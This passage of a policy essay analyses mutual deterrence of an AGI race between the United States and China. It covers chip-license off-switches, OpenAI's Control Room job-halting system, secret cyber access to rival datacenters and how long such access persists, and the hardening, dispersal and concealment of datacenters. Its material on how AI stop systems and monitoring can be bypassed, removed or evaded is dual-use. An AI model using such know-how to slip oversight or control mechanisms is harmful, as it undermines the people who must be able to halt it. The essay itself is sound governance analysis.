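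Washington has also gained more control over rented chips. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires overseas datacenters to have an American license if they supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Datacenters already over the limit have until February 17, 2027, to comply. By refusing licenses, the United States could cut Chinese companies off from large amounts of foreign computing without disabling any chips.

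### Why a supplier's switch is one-sided

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, while China increasingly builds its own. A disable switch in Nvidia's chips would let the United States stop some of China's computing but give China no power over American datacenters.

A disable switch would also become less useful as China replaced American chips. In August 2025, soon after the regulator questioned Nvidia, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Using a switch even once would give every foreign customer a reason to look for another supplier. American export policy also limits how many chips in China a switch could disable. Another of the bills that Scott approved would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

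### Exchanging switches

The arrangement would be mutual if the chips at America's declared AI sites needed licenses from China to run, and the chips at China's sites needed licenses from the United States. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar scheme in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding licenses. They do not expect states to withhold licenses regularly. A state falling behind could use the threat to bargain for a slower race or a share of the leader's technology. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a "less explosive" version of MAIM.

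Exchanged licenses would reduce the incentive to strike first. A state needs only its signing key to refuse a license, so it could still retaliate after losing all its frontier compute. Suppose that, with the 30-day licenses renewed every 10 days, the United States secretly decides to refuse China. China finds out at its next renewal, when its chips have 20 days left. If it immediately refuses the United States, American chips stop 20 to 30 days later. By moving first, the United States gains at most 10 more days of computing than China.

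This stability depends on chips that stop when they lose contact with the office that licenses them. If the United States destroyed China's licensing office, it would cut off its own supply of licenses, so it could not escape retaliation that way. If the chips kept running without contact, destroying the office would remove China's ability to retaliate, and each side would have a reason to attack the other's office first.

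Refusing a license would also be easier to threaten than a blackout or a missile strike, since it destroys nothing and leaves the neighbors' electricity on. But a state might then be tempted to refuse licenses during a trade dispute, so a treaty would have to limit the reasons for refusal.

As the earlier worked example showed, even a perfectly reliable switch would not deter a race that the rival was unlikely to detect. The exchange would also not cover chips without the mechanism. If a country's computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a switch, the old chips would still provide a quarter of its capacity after two years. Aarne and Petrie say that states would have to register and manage these older chips. Licensing helps with another way of cheating, in which a state reports some chips as lost and moves them to a secret site. The rival could refuse to renew the missing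 chips' licenses, and the chips would stop working wherever they were.

Each side would have to trust a mechanism that its rival might have helped design. Aarne and Petrie think each bloc could build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want enclosures the other could not open. They doubt this would work for the circuit that checks licenses, because the designer could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the other side's chips in unexpected ways. They note past speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. One remedy is for the rivals to design the circuit together and justify every choice. Another is to give each device two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if the processors disagree. The rivals would also have to check that factories had followed the design. If a cheat slipped in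 1,000 compromised devices, closely examining a random one in every thousand finished devices would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, find that no single technique gives sufficient protection and recommend combining several.

### Giving the switch to a third party

A neutral body could hold the switch instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a central authority, such as a national regulator or a treaty body, should set computing quotas and issue temporary licenses. If a treaty body did this, China could not shut down American datacenters over an unrelated quarrel. But neither country could shut down the other's datacenters itself, and each would depend on outside officials to act in time. Those officials would need to know what the chips were doing. *Technical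 Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that there may be no organization that every party would trust with such detailed knowledge of its AI programs.

Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the signing keys. The choice of parties determines who can stop the chips. The table shows possible rules for American chips. Chinese chips would follow the same rules with the two countries reversed.

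| Signature the chips need | What would stop American chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| China's | China refuses | China could refuse for any reason |
| A neutral body's | The neutral body refuses | China cannot act by itself |
| Any one of the United States, China and the neutral body | All three refuse | The United States can always license itself |
| Any two of the three | China and the neutral body both refuse | Both rivals would put pressure on the neutral body |

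Aarne and Petrie mention the "any one" rule as a protection against abuse, because all participating states would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. It could work against a smuggler or a rogue company, but it would not let the United States and China restrain each other. The "any two" rule would let them do so if the neutral body were willing to side against a superpower.

### Using a company's own stop system

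A joint off-switch could also work through the systems that AI companies use to stop their own models. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统*, monitoring software sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay arises because the system briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay.

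If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. In effect, each job runs on a license that lasts 35 seconds. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company says it has other ways to take down the models it offers to the public.

OpenAI built Control Room for its own use. But the two governments could agree that frontier jobs at American companies also need China's permission, and that Chinese companies will install an equivalent for the United States. This switch would be much faster than 30-day chip licenses and could stop a single job. But OpenAI writes and runs the software, so it could remove the Chinese check if Washington asked. A system that works by refusing output might also fail to stop pre-training, in which the chips mostly adjust a model's weights.

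Chip licenses could serve as a backup for both problems. While the American side cooperated, the company's system could stop a job in 35 seconds. If the American side stopped cooperating, China could refuse to renew the licenses, and the chips would stop within 20 to 30 days.

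## Whether a secret capability can deter

Both governments would know about an agreed switch in each other's chips. But hidden access to a rival's network can't deter a government that doesn't know such sabotage is possible. If the state with the access proves that it can get in, the rival can lock it out.

### Why proof can destroy the threat

The argument has four steps:

1. A threat of sabotage restrains a government only if the government believes the sabotage would work.
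2. Governments sometimes bluff, so a sensible rival will want evidence about its own systems before it gives up an important project.
3. That evidence shows the rival's engineers where to look, and once they find the way in, they can usually close it.
4. A state can therefore keep its access working or threaten with it, but usually not both.

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) calls this the cyber commitment problem. A vague threat doesn't solve it, because a state with no access could make the same one. Nuclear weapons largely avoid the problem, since a country that knows about its enemy's missiles still can't reliably stop them. The Soviet Union lost little by parading its missiles through Red Square and leaving its bases open to American satellites. By contrast, within weeks of Stuxnet's discovery, engineers patched the flaws it used. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that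 cyber operations are "far better suited for winning than warning."

The problem is worst for the most powerful capabilities. A way into a training cluster is especially valuable if it depends on a flaw that nobody else has found, but a single disclosure of that flaw can end the access. A state could more easily threaten to flood a company's website with traffic, because that doesn't depend on a hidden flaw, but the attack would barely affect a training run.

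Secrecy can also allow the race that the capability was supposed to prevent. In the earlier worked example, a 64% chance of being stopped was enough to deter a race for the smaller prize. But if the United States didn't know about China's hidden access and put the chance at 20%, racing would look worth 3.8, more than the 3 from restraint, so it would race. China would then have to let the project finish or try to sabotage it, which might well work.

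### What Washington did with its Cold War secrets

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should consider how unusual it is and how easily the rival could counter it. In the 1960s the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. According to East German intelligence, the United States also had a program called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet command systems. Washington had good reason to keep the program secret, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

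In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defense communications to show that Moscow was lying. The ability to intercept them was hardly unique, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

Stealth aircraft are the most encouraging case for deterrence. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its aircraft could evade radar, but fed them false information about how the aircraft did it. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft.

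*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if the rival might fail to counter it. States have more reason to reveal a capability during a long peacetime rivalry than during a crisis, because a display of strength can also win over allies (Holmes, 2020, *Article Review 145*).

Hidden access to an AI datacenter would usually be easy to counter. A leading developer has skilled engineers and strong reason to act quickly, and it can often fix a flaw without rebuilding anything. By Green and Long's reasoning, an attacker should therefore keep such access secret unless it could easily get back in. These few cases are only a rough guide, since none involved breaking into a computer that its owner could inspect and repair.

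### When to use access that may not last

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model a state that has a way into a rival's computers and must decide when to use it. Persistence, P, is the probability that the access will still work in the next period if the state doesn't use it now. Stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work if the state does use it. The state knows the current stakes, meaning how much it could gain by acting now, but it knows only how likely various stakes are in the future. Its best policy is to choose a threshold and act whenever the stakes reach it. The value of the access is then

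V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

where p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the present value of a gain of 1 in the next period. The best threshold is the one that makes V largest.

Low persistence favors acting early, since the state may lose access before a better occasion arrives. Low stealth favors waiting, because the state may get only one use. So does the prospect of rare occasions with enormous stakes.

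If hidden access to a datacenter has a 90% chance of surviving each month, the chance that it still works is about 28% after a year (0.9<sup>12</sup>), 8% after two years, and 2% after three.

Secret flaws used to last much longer. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, reported an average life of 6.9 years for flaws and the attacks built on them, and estimated that outsiders independently found about 5.7% of the flaws each year. A quarter of all the flaws studied lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half years, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. If flaws expired at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 86% survived each year.

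The table applies Axelrod and Iliev's equation to both survival rates. It uses two assumptions from their main example, that w is 0.9 a year and that using the access halves its chance of surviving.

| Chance that unused access survives a year | Best threshold if stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | Best threshold if stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 |
|---|---|---|
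| 86% | 3 | 16 |
| 28% | 1 (act at once) | 2 |

When the stakes can reach 32, a state with long-lived access waits for an occasion worth at least 16, which comes one year in three on average. A state with short-lived access acts on any occasion worth at least 2, which comes five years in six.

A standoff that lasts for years requires more patience than that. Each state has to leave its rival's datacenters alone for as long as the rival shows restraint, but if its access will probably expire within a year, it has a reason to use that access over a lesser quarrel. The model leaves out the value of deterring the rival, and the table leaves out the damage from retaliation. Including either would make a state more patient. Axelrod and Iliev also consider only one attacker. If both states hold short-lived access, each has reason to expect the other to act early, which strengthens the incentive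 to strike first.

Axelrod and Iliev find that Stuxnet fits their model. It relied on four previously unknown flaws, so its makers had reason to use it before someone fixed them. Another of their cases resembles control over a rival's chip supply. In September 2010, after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain, China abruptly stopped exporting rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China then controlled 97% of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but later joined the United States and others in investing in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have saved such long-lasting leverage for higher stakes.

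### Making the threat believable

A state with a reputation for skilled hacking might not need to reveal a specific capability to deter rivals. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that such a reputation can discourage serious challenges in general, and think the exposure of Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks of intelligence documents probably gave the United States some of this benefit. In 2015 President Obama said publicly that the United States was "still the best at this."

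Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, objects that general hacking skill doesn't guarantee access to a particular system. A missile threatens everything within range, but even a skilled hacker can't be sure of breaking into a network before trying. China's leaders could believe that American hackers are excellent and still doubt that those hackers can get into a particular new datacenter in Inner Mongolia.

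An intrusion that the victim discovers is more convincing than a boast. After Volt Typhoon was exposed, American utilities could remove the hackers they had found but could not be sure they had found them all. But Gartzke and Lindsay warn that such a discovery also reveals hostile intentions and can worsen a crisis even after the victim has repaired its systems.

A state could also demonstrate its capability on a small scale, which a RAND report calls "brandishing." According to ClearanceJobs (2013), brandishing is meant to show that the capability exists, suggest when the state might use it, and indicate that it would do real harm. According to RAND's summary (OverDrive, 2013), brandishing could backfire if others misinterpret it.

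China might demonstrate a secret shutdown capability by halting an American training run for an hour and then letting it resume. The developer might blame a fault unless China took credit, but then the developer's engineers would know to look for an intrusion, and Washington might treat the demonstration as an attack. Success against one company's system would also be little evidence that China could shut down another's.

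China could try to show the effect while hiding the method, as the United States did with stealth aircraft. But the developer could examine the affected machines in its own building, whereas the Soviets had no stealth bomber to take apart. Complete secrecy also limits practice, and Holmes points out that a weapon may perform badly if its users have never practiced with it under realistic conditions.

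Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that partial disclosure can make a rival spend money on countermeasures to a threat it only partly understands. The spending might slow an AI project slightly, but it would also make the datacenters harder to attack. Libicki argues that in the long run, the threat of a cyberattack is worth no more than the cost of reducing the risk to a tolerable level. A government that expects AI to decide its rivalry would probably pay for better security before giving up the project.

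A state with several independent ways into a rival's datacenters could reveal one as proof and keep the rest secret. If each has a 28% chance of lasting a year, the chance that at least one survives the year is about 81% with five and 96% with ten. Over three years, the chance falls to about 20% even with ten. To keep an average of five open, the state would have to find a new one about every two months. These figures assume that each fails independently, which is optimistic. A developer that discovers one will search for others, and a move to new chips or software could close several at once.

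Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that a state could threaten openly for a while if it had other routes into its rival's systems or had planted malware that was hard to remove. They expect the advantage to be brief, and a rival that had made concessions could withdraw them once it had cleaned its systems.

Uncertainty may also make a government cautious. In the worked example, where detection and sabotage each work 80% of the time, doubt about whether the rival has hidden access has the same effect as doubt about whether it is willing to act. A vague threat could therefore prevent a race for the smaller prize if the racing state thought it slightly more likely than not that the rival had access, but it could not prevent a race for the larger prize.

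Libicki argues that leaders tempted to challenge the United States are usually optimists, who can tell themselves that a cyberattack will fail or do little damage. He thinks the more predictable of two threats with the same expected harm should deter more. Gartzke and Lindsay add that ambiguity lets a state without the capability pretend to have it. This gives others a reason to doubt states that are telling the truth.

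### Whether AI shortens the life of secret access

Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more effort to find flaws would lower their persistence, the chance that a flaw saved for later stays usable, and lead states to attack sooner. AI has greatly increased that effort. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that the number of publicly disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code became several times more common. A state would especially want to save such long-lived flaws for a crisis. But the time from a report to a fix had not noticeably changed, so AI has sped up discovery more than repair so far.

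A monthly persistence of 0.9 would mean that secret flaws were expiring nearly nine times as fast as in the older data. Lbath and colleagues report no change that large, but access to a particular datacenter can also end for simpler reasons, such as a new password or a new generation of machines.

China's hidden access to American systems may be expiring faster than American access to Chinese systems. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these organizations with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which could not use the model. The organizations with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others and fixed flaws as quickly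 as before. They included Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which supply AI datacenters. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on a test of building working attacks, compared with 57.2 for Mythos Preview.

However, Mosk found no change in the number of flaws attackers exploited. The share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, but much of that fall could reflect the larger number of disclosures. It is therefore unclear whether attackers are running short of flaws. The American advantage may also be temporary, since Lbath and colleagues found that models anyone can download caught up within months at finding and confirming flaws.

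The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that AI also helps attackers replace the access they lose. Suppose that each month a state has a 10% chance of losing access if it has it, and a 30% chance of regaining access if it doesn't. In the long run, the state will have access 75% of the time. That share stays the same if AI doubles both chances, but falls to 60% if AI doubles only the chance of losing access.

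A state that expected to regain access quickly could reveal a flaw without losing its threat, because the threat would depend on its skill rather than on that flaw. This would partly solve the commitment problem. But a race could be decided during the weeks or months when the state had no access.

### A switch that both sides know about

An openly agreed switch would create a different temptation. It might work many times, and Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that a state will use a capability over smaller stakes if the capability is likely to survive being used. But unlike hidden access, the switch would keep its value after being disclosed, because knowing how a chip checks its licenses would not help the chip's owner forge one. The two governments could test the switch on a few chips each year, and every successful test would make the threat more believable.

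## Hardening, dispersal and remote siting

A government that thinks its rival could shut down its datacenters may hold back its AI projects, as supporters of deterrence hope. It may also make the datacenters harder to shut down by burying them, guarding their networks, spreading the work over many sites, hiding the sites or moving them out of reach. Each measure stops some kinds of attack but not others. Analysts disagree about whether these measures would calm a rival or provoke it.

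### Burying a datacenter

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground datacenter would take three to five times as long to build as a surface one, cost more, and be harder to cool. Since the Abilene datacenter takes about two years to build, an underground equivalent would take six to ten years. Few governments would accept that delay while American developers lead by only six to nine months.

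There is little independent evidence on building times, and it comes from older, smaller projects. The United States took about five years in the 1960s to build its air defense command center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Iran was digging its Fordow enrichment plant into a mountain by 2007 and began enriching uranium there around the end of 2011. Those times are a little over twice Abilene's, but neither site had to remove nearly as much heat as a large AI datacenter, so a factor of three is plausible, though a factor of five is harder to support. A developer could also save time by reusing an old mine or bunker, as several Scandinavian datacenters have done.

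Money is a smaller obstacle. In Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, Larry Hall, who owns a bunker real estate firm, estimated that a nuclear-hardened underground datacenter in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground. For a four-million-square-foot site, the difference would be about $4 billion, or one-eighth of Abilene's estimated total cost. The share is this small because most of the money in an AI datacenter goes to equipment, which costs the same wherever it is installed.

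Cooling is harder, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If Colossus 2's 946 megawatts of computing equipment were underground and cooled by water that warmed by 10°C, the pumps would have to move about 23 cubic meters of water every second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The cooling towers and substation would have to stay on the surface. An attacker could halt training by destroying this surface equipment, but the chips would survive and could run again once the owner replaced it.

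Depth is not a complete defense either. In June 2025 the United States dropped twelve of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, though early assessments of the damage differed widely.

### Guarding the network

Every AI company needs protection against criminals, so better network security is the least suspicious of these measures. Two arguments for it have nothing to do with racing China. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, share more information with companies and pay for security research. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that federal agencies increasingly depend on AI, so an interruption at a datacenter could spread to other essential systems.

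Good security slows research, because engineers can no longer move code, data and model weights around freely. But the slowdown looks bearable. If security slowed a developer by 10%, the developer would lose 1.2 months a year against a rival that didn't slow down, so a six-month lead would last five years. Even so, isolation can't keep out every attack, because engineers still have to bring in new software and hardware. Stuxnet, for example, reached a plant that had no internet connection.

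Strong security would remove the most covert way of stopping a project, leaving a rival with only more overt ones. It would also keep out spies who might have reported that the project was harmless.

### Spreading a training run over many sites

Chips in different cities can train a model together only if they regularly combine what they have learned. A model with a trillion weights produces about two terabytes of updates at two bytes per weight. Sending them over a one-terabit-per-second link takes 16 seconds, and repeating that after every training step could waste much of the chips' time. Letting each site work alone for longer reduces this delay. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained small models in eight separate groups of chips that exchanged updates 500 times less often than usual, with no loss of quality. At that frequency, the 16-second transfer would add an average of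 about 0.03 seconds per step.

Large companies with their own fiber-optic cables have gone furthest in spreading training across sites. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several datacenters. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to work on the same training job. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites. Training runs over the ordinary internet were much smaller. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents, using roughly one six-hundredth of the computation Meta used for its largest model that year.

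Suppose a developer divides a training run equally among ten sites, and an attacker destroys three of them when 45 days of work remain. If the software can continue without the lost sites, the remaining work takes about 64 days. If a single site had held the whole run, destroying that site would have stopped the run. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Most frontier training now takes place at far fewer sites, so his argument overstates the attacker's task today, but it would become more accurate as developers spread out.

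Dispersal offers little protection against sabotage of the training software. All ten sites would run the same code and exchange updates, so corruption at one could spread to the others. An intruder would also have ten places to get in instead of one.

### Hiding datacenters

Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that underground or distributed computing might let a state develop AGI in relative secrecy. A site the size of Colossus 2 would be hard to hide even underground, because satellites could photograph the excavation and detect the heat the site must release. Even the public American Landsat satellites measure surface temperature, in pixels about 100 meters across. Western intelligence services discovered Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009, and a gigawatt datacenter would need far more power lines, water and trucks than Fordow.

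Small sites are easier to hide because they look like ordinary datacenters. A state could divide a gigawatt among 50 sites of 20 megawatts each. Epoch AI's analysts miss many such sites in satellite images. But the state would have to train its models across distant sites, and records of chip purchases might still reveal the project. China is probably better placed to try this than the United States, where companies announce their sites to investors and seek permits from local officials.

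Hiding datacenters could be dangerous for a state if a rival finds one of them. The rival would suspect that there were others, and might treat an ordinary datacenter as part of a bid for dominance.

### Abroad, at sea and in orbit

American companies build datacenters abroad mainly for electricity, money and customers. The largest such plan is a five-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI was to use a fifth of the campus's capacity but had signed no lease by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that datacenters may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival. The host government can also shut down a foreign site. A rival might expect a milder response to an attack on a datacenter in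 the UAE than to an attack on one in Texas.

The sea offers plenty of cold water for cooling. From 2018 to 2020 Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule on the seabed off Scotland, and they failed one-eighth as often as similar servers on land. But the capsule drew about 240 kilowatts, roughly one four-thousandth of Colossus 2's computing load. A Chinese undersea datacenter off Shanghai has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts, about one-fortieth of that load. Operators cannot easily repair machines on the seabed, and power and data usually reach them through a cable from the shore, which a navy could cut.

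A satellite in orbit has constant sunlight but no air or water to carry heat away, so it can only radiate its heat. A flat panel at 27°C radiates at most about 900 watts per square meter, counting both faces, so Colossus 2's computing equipment would need about a square kilometer of panel. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip, and Google was planning two test satellites for early 2027. An orbital datacenter would be easy to track, and the United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites in tests.

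### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf datacenters

The Iran war of 2026 gave the first real evidence of what happens when a state attacks large commercial datacenters. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each region into availability zones, groups of datacenters with separate power and cooling. Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026) reported that on March 1, as Iran retaliated for American and Israeli attacks, objects hit an AWS site in the UAE, causing sparks and a fire, and the site temporarily lost power. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 AWS services went down in the region.

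The next day, AWS said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that another drone had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and firefighting caused water damage. Two of the three UAE zones remained "significantly impaired," according to an AWS post quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. AWS said it expected recovery to be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

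AWS confirmed a new disruption in Bahrain on March 24 after drone attacks in the area, according to *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (Arab News, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months later, and Iranian state media said the missiles had destroyed it. Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the American military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

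Haranas quotes AWS as saying that most customers had resumed operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. But in mid-September, six months after the first strikes, the company announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. It was still replacing the damaged infrastructure and gave no completion date.

Availability zones protect well against accidents, which rarely hit several zones at once, but an attacker can choose to hit them all. AWS said that the damage in Bahrain extended across multiple zones and exceeded what its services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). A developer that spreads its training over several sites should likewise expect a rival to attack more than one.

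The strikes show that fairly cheap weapons can put a datacenter out of action for months, but they are weaker evidence of how an attack would affect frontier training. A cloud region runs thousands of separate services, many of which need only a few machines and can move wherever there is room. A developer could store copies of a half-trained model elsewhere just as easily, but it could resume training at full speed only if it found tens of thousands of suitable chips that nobody else was using. In that respect, an attack would disrupt frontier training more than cloud services. However, a government that considered a training run vital would probably rebuild faster than Amazon, which had to make repairs in a war zone and could serve its customers from other regions in the meantime. The Gulf sites were also much closer to Iran than American datacenters are to China.

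Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising its plan for the five-gigawatt, ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi because of the war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Iran had published satellite footage of OpenAI's part of the campus and called it a potential target, according to The Next Web. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that a network of smaller, hardened sites will replace the single campus. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran failed to end the region's AI ambitions. So far the attacks seem to have led to more hardening than restraint, though Iran was fighting a war, not trying to deter an AI race.

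### Keeping datacenters away from cities

In 1962 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed that in a nuclear war each side should aim at the other's forces and spare its cities. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this idea of city avoidance to AI and recommend building large datacenters in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to a wider war. Many existing sites aren't remote. Colossus 2, for example, is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people.

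Building a datacenter far from people protects the public, but it also makes a rival more willing to attack. In the earlier worked example with the smaller prize, detection and shutdown each work 80% of the time. If the datacenter is in a city and the rival is so reluctant to bomb it that it would act only 40% of the time, racing is worth 3.46, more than the 3 from restraint. If the datacenter is in a desert and the rival would act 70% of the time, racing is worth only 2.31, so remote siting makes restraint the better choice.

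But a rival that is more willing to attack a real bid for dominance may also be more willing to attack on a mistaken suspicion or during some other dispute. In the example, restraint loses its advantage if a restrained state expects more than a 17% chance of such an attack. Remote siting therefore helps deterrence only if the rival has good intelligence and uses its shutdown capability only to stop bids for dominance.

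*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a September 2026 report in which a former national security official in the Obama administration raised the possibility of military strikes on Chinese datacenters to keep China from reaching AGI. Remote siting would remove one of the main objections to such strikes, but they would still risk war with China.

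### Whether hardening calms a rival or provokes it

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to renounce hardening. Under MAIM, states trust that they could stop a rival's dangerous project because its datacenters are exposed, so a state that fortifies its datacenters appears to be preparing a bid for dominance. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader who defends MAIM says states might also agree to keep their compute concentrated, even once technology allows them to disperse it, and to disclose its location and use.

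*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), proposes making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. A country that could ride out an attack would be a less tempting target, and one that could cope with a rival's AGI would have less reason to attack first. The strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down. Mazarr similarly argues for hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence because it relies on threats to strike first.

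The argument in *Rideout* depends on Beijing believing that American resilience is defensive. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous critique of the paper, objects that China might see the same measures as preparation for a technological monopoly. The UAE is hardening its sites because Iran attacked its territory, so hardening does not prove a bid for dominance. But a rival that cannot see the motive may still assume that dominance is the aim.

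China's best policy depends heavily on whether the hardening is finished. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that an American project is a bid for dominance, and that China would lose 100 points if the bid succeeded. China loses 20 points if it attacks, and the attack has an 80% chance of stopping the project, or 10% once the site is hardened. Within a year China will know what the project is for. The table shows China's expected loss from each policy.

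| China's policy | Site stays exposed | Site will be hardened within the year | Site is already hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 30 | 30 | 65 |
| Wait, and attack only if the project is a bid for dominance | 20 | 55 | 55 |
| Never attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |

China does best to wait if the site stays exposed, and to leave it alone if it is already hardened. It does best to attack immediately only while the hardening is under way, because it is about to lose its chance. RAND's argument therefore applies to a country that has already become resilient, while the warning from Hendrycks and colleagues applies to the years in which a country is trying to become so. Those years could be many if burying a datacenter really takes three to five times as long as building on the surface. Peace through completed hardening also allows the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

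The two sides are partly talking about different goals. A state can protect its ability to respond to an attack, as the nuclear powers did, or it can protect the project that its rival wants to deter. Every measure described above can do either.

| Measure | Protects the ability to respond | Protects the project | What could still stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burial | A small site for AI used in retaliation | The main training site | Destroying the cooling or power equipment on the surface |
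| Network security | Military networks and the keys for chip licenses | The software that controls training | A missile strike or a long power cut |
| Dispersal | Copies of finished models at many sites | One training run shared by many sites | Corrupting the software that all the sites use |
| Concealment | The location of forces that the rival knows exist | Training sites that the rival doesn't know exist | Very little until the rival finds them |
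| Foreign, undersea or orbital sites | Backup copies and communications | The main training site | Cutting the links, or pressure on a host government |

A rival can most easily tell the two purposes apart by a site's size. A buried site with a few thousand chips could run many copies of a finished model for cyber operations but could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, while one with 200,000 chips could do both. Concealment is the hardest to judge, because a rival cannot be sure the hidden part is small without knowing how much is hidden.

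*Rideout*'s stated aims include avoiding disruption to American technological progress, which implies protecting the AI projects as well as the ability to respond. Protecting the projects is consistent with RAND's rejection of preventive attacks, but it would weaken China's ability to deter the United States from racing. Mazarr responds that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so China would have less to fear from a protected American project. If he is wrong, protecting the project from attack would remove a restraint on the United States when China most wanted one.

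Partial hardening could leave missiles as the only means of sabotage that still works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are open to carefully designed deterrence but warn that it becomes dangerously unstable in that situation. A state that could no longer hack its rival's training run or cut off its power supply would have to choose between accepting the project and starting a war. It would probably put off the decision as long as possible, and its rival might mistake the delay for acceptance.

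Network security is the measure most likely to leave a rival no way to stop a project except missiles, but it is also the hardest for states to give up, because it keeps terrorists and criminals away from the model weights. An agreed switch in the chips would ease this trade-off. Chips that need a rival's license would stop without one whether they were in a bunker, on the seabed or spread over 50 sites, so a state could guard its networks closely and its rival could still stop the project without a missile.

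## Whether mutual sabotage deterrence already exists

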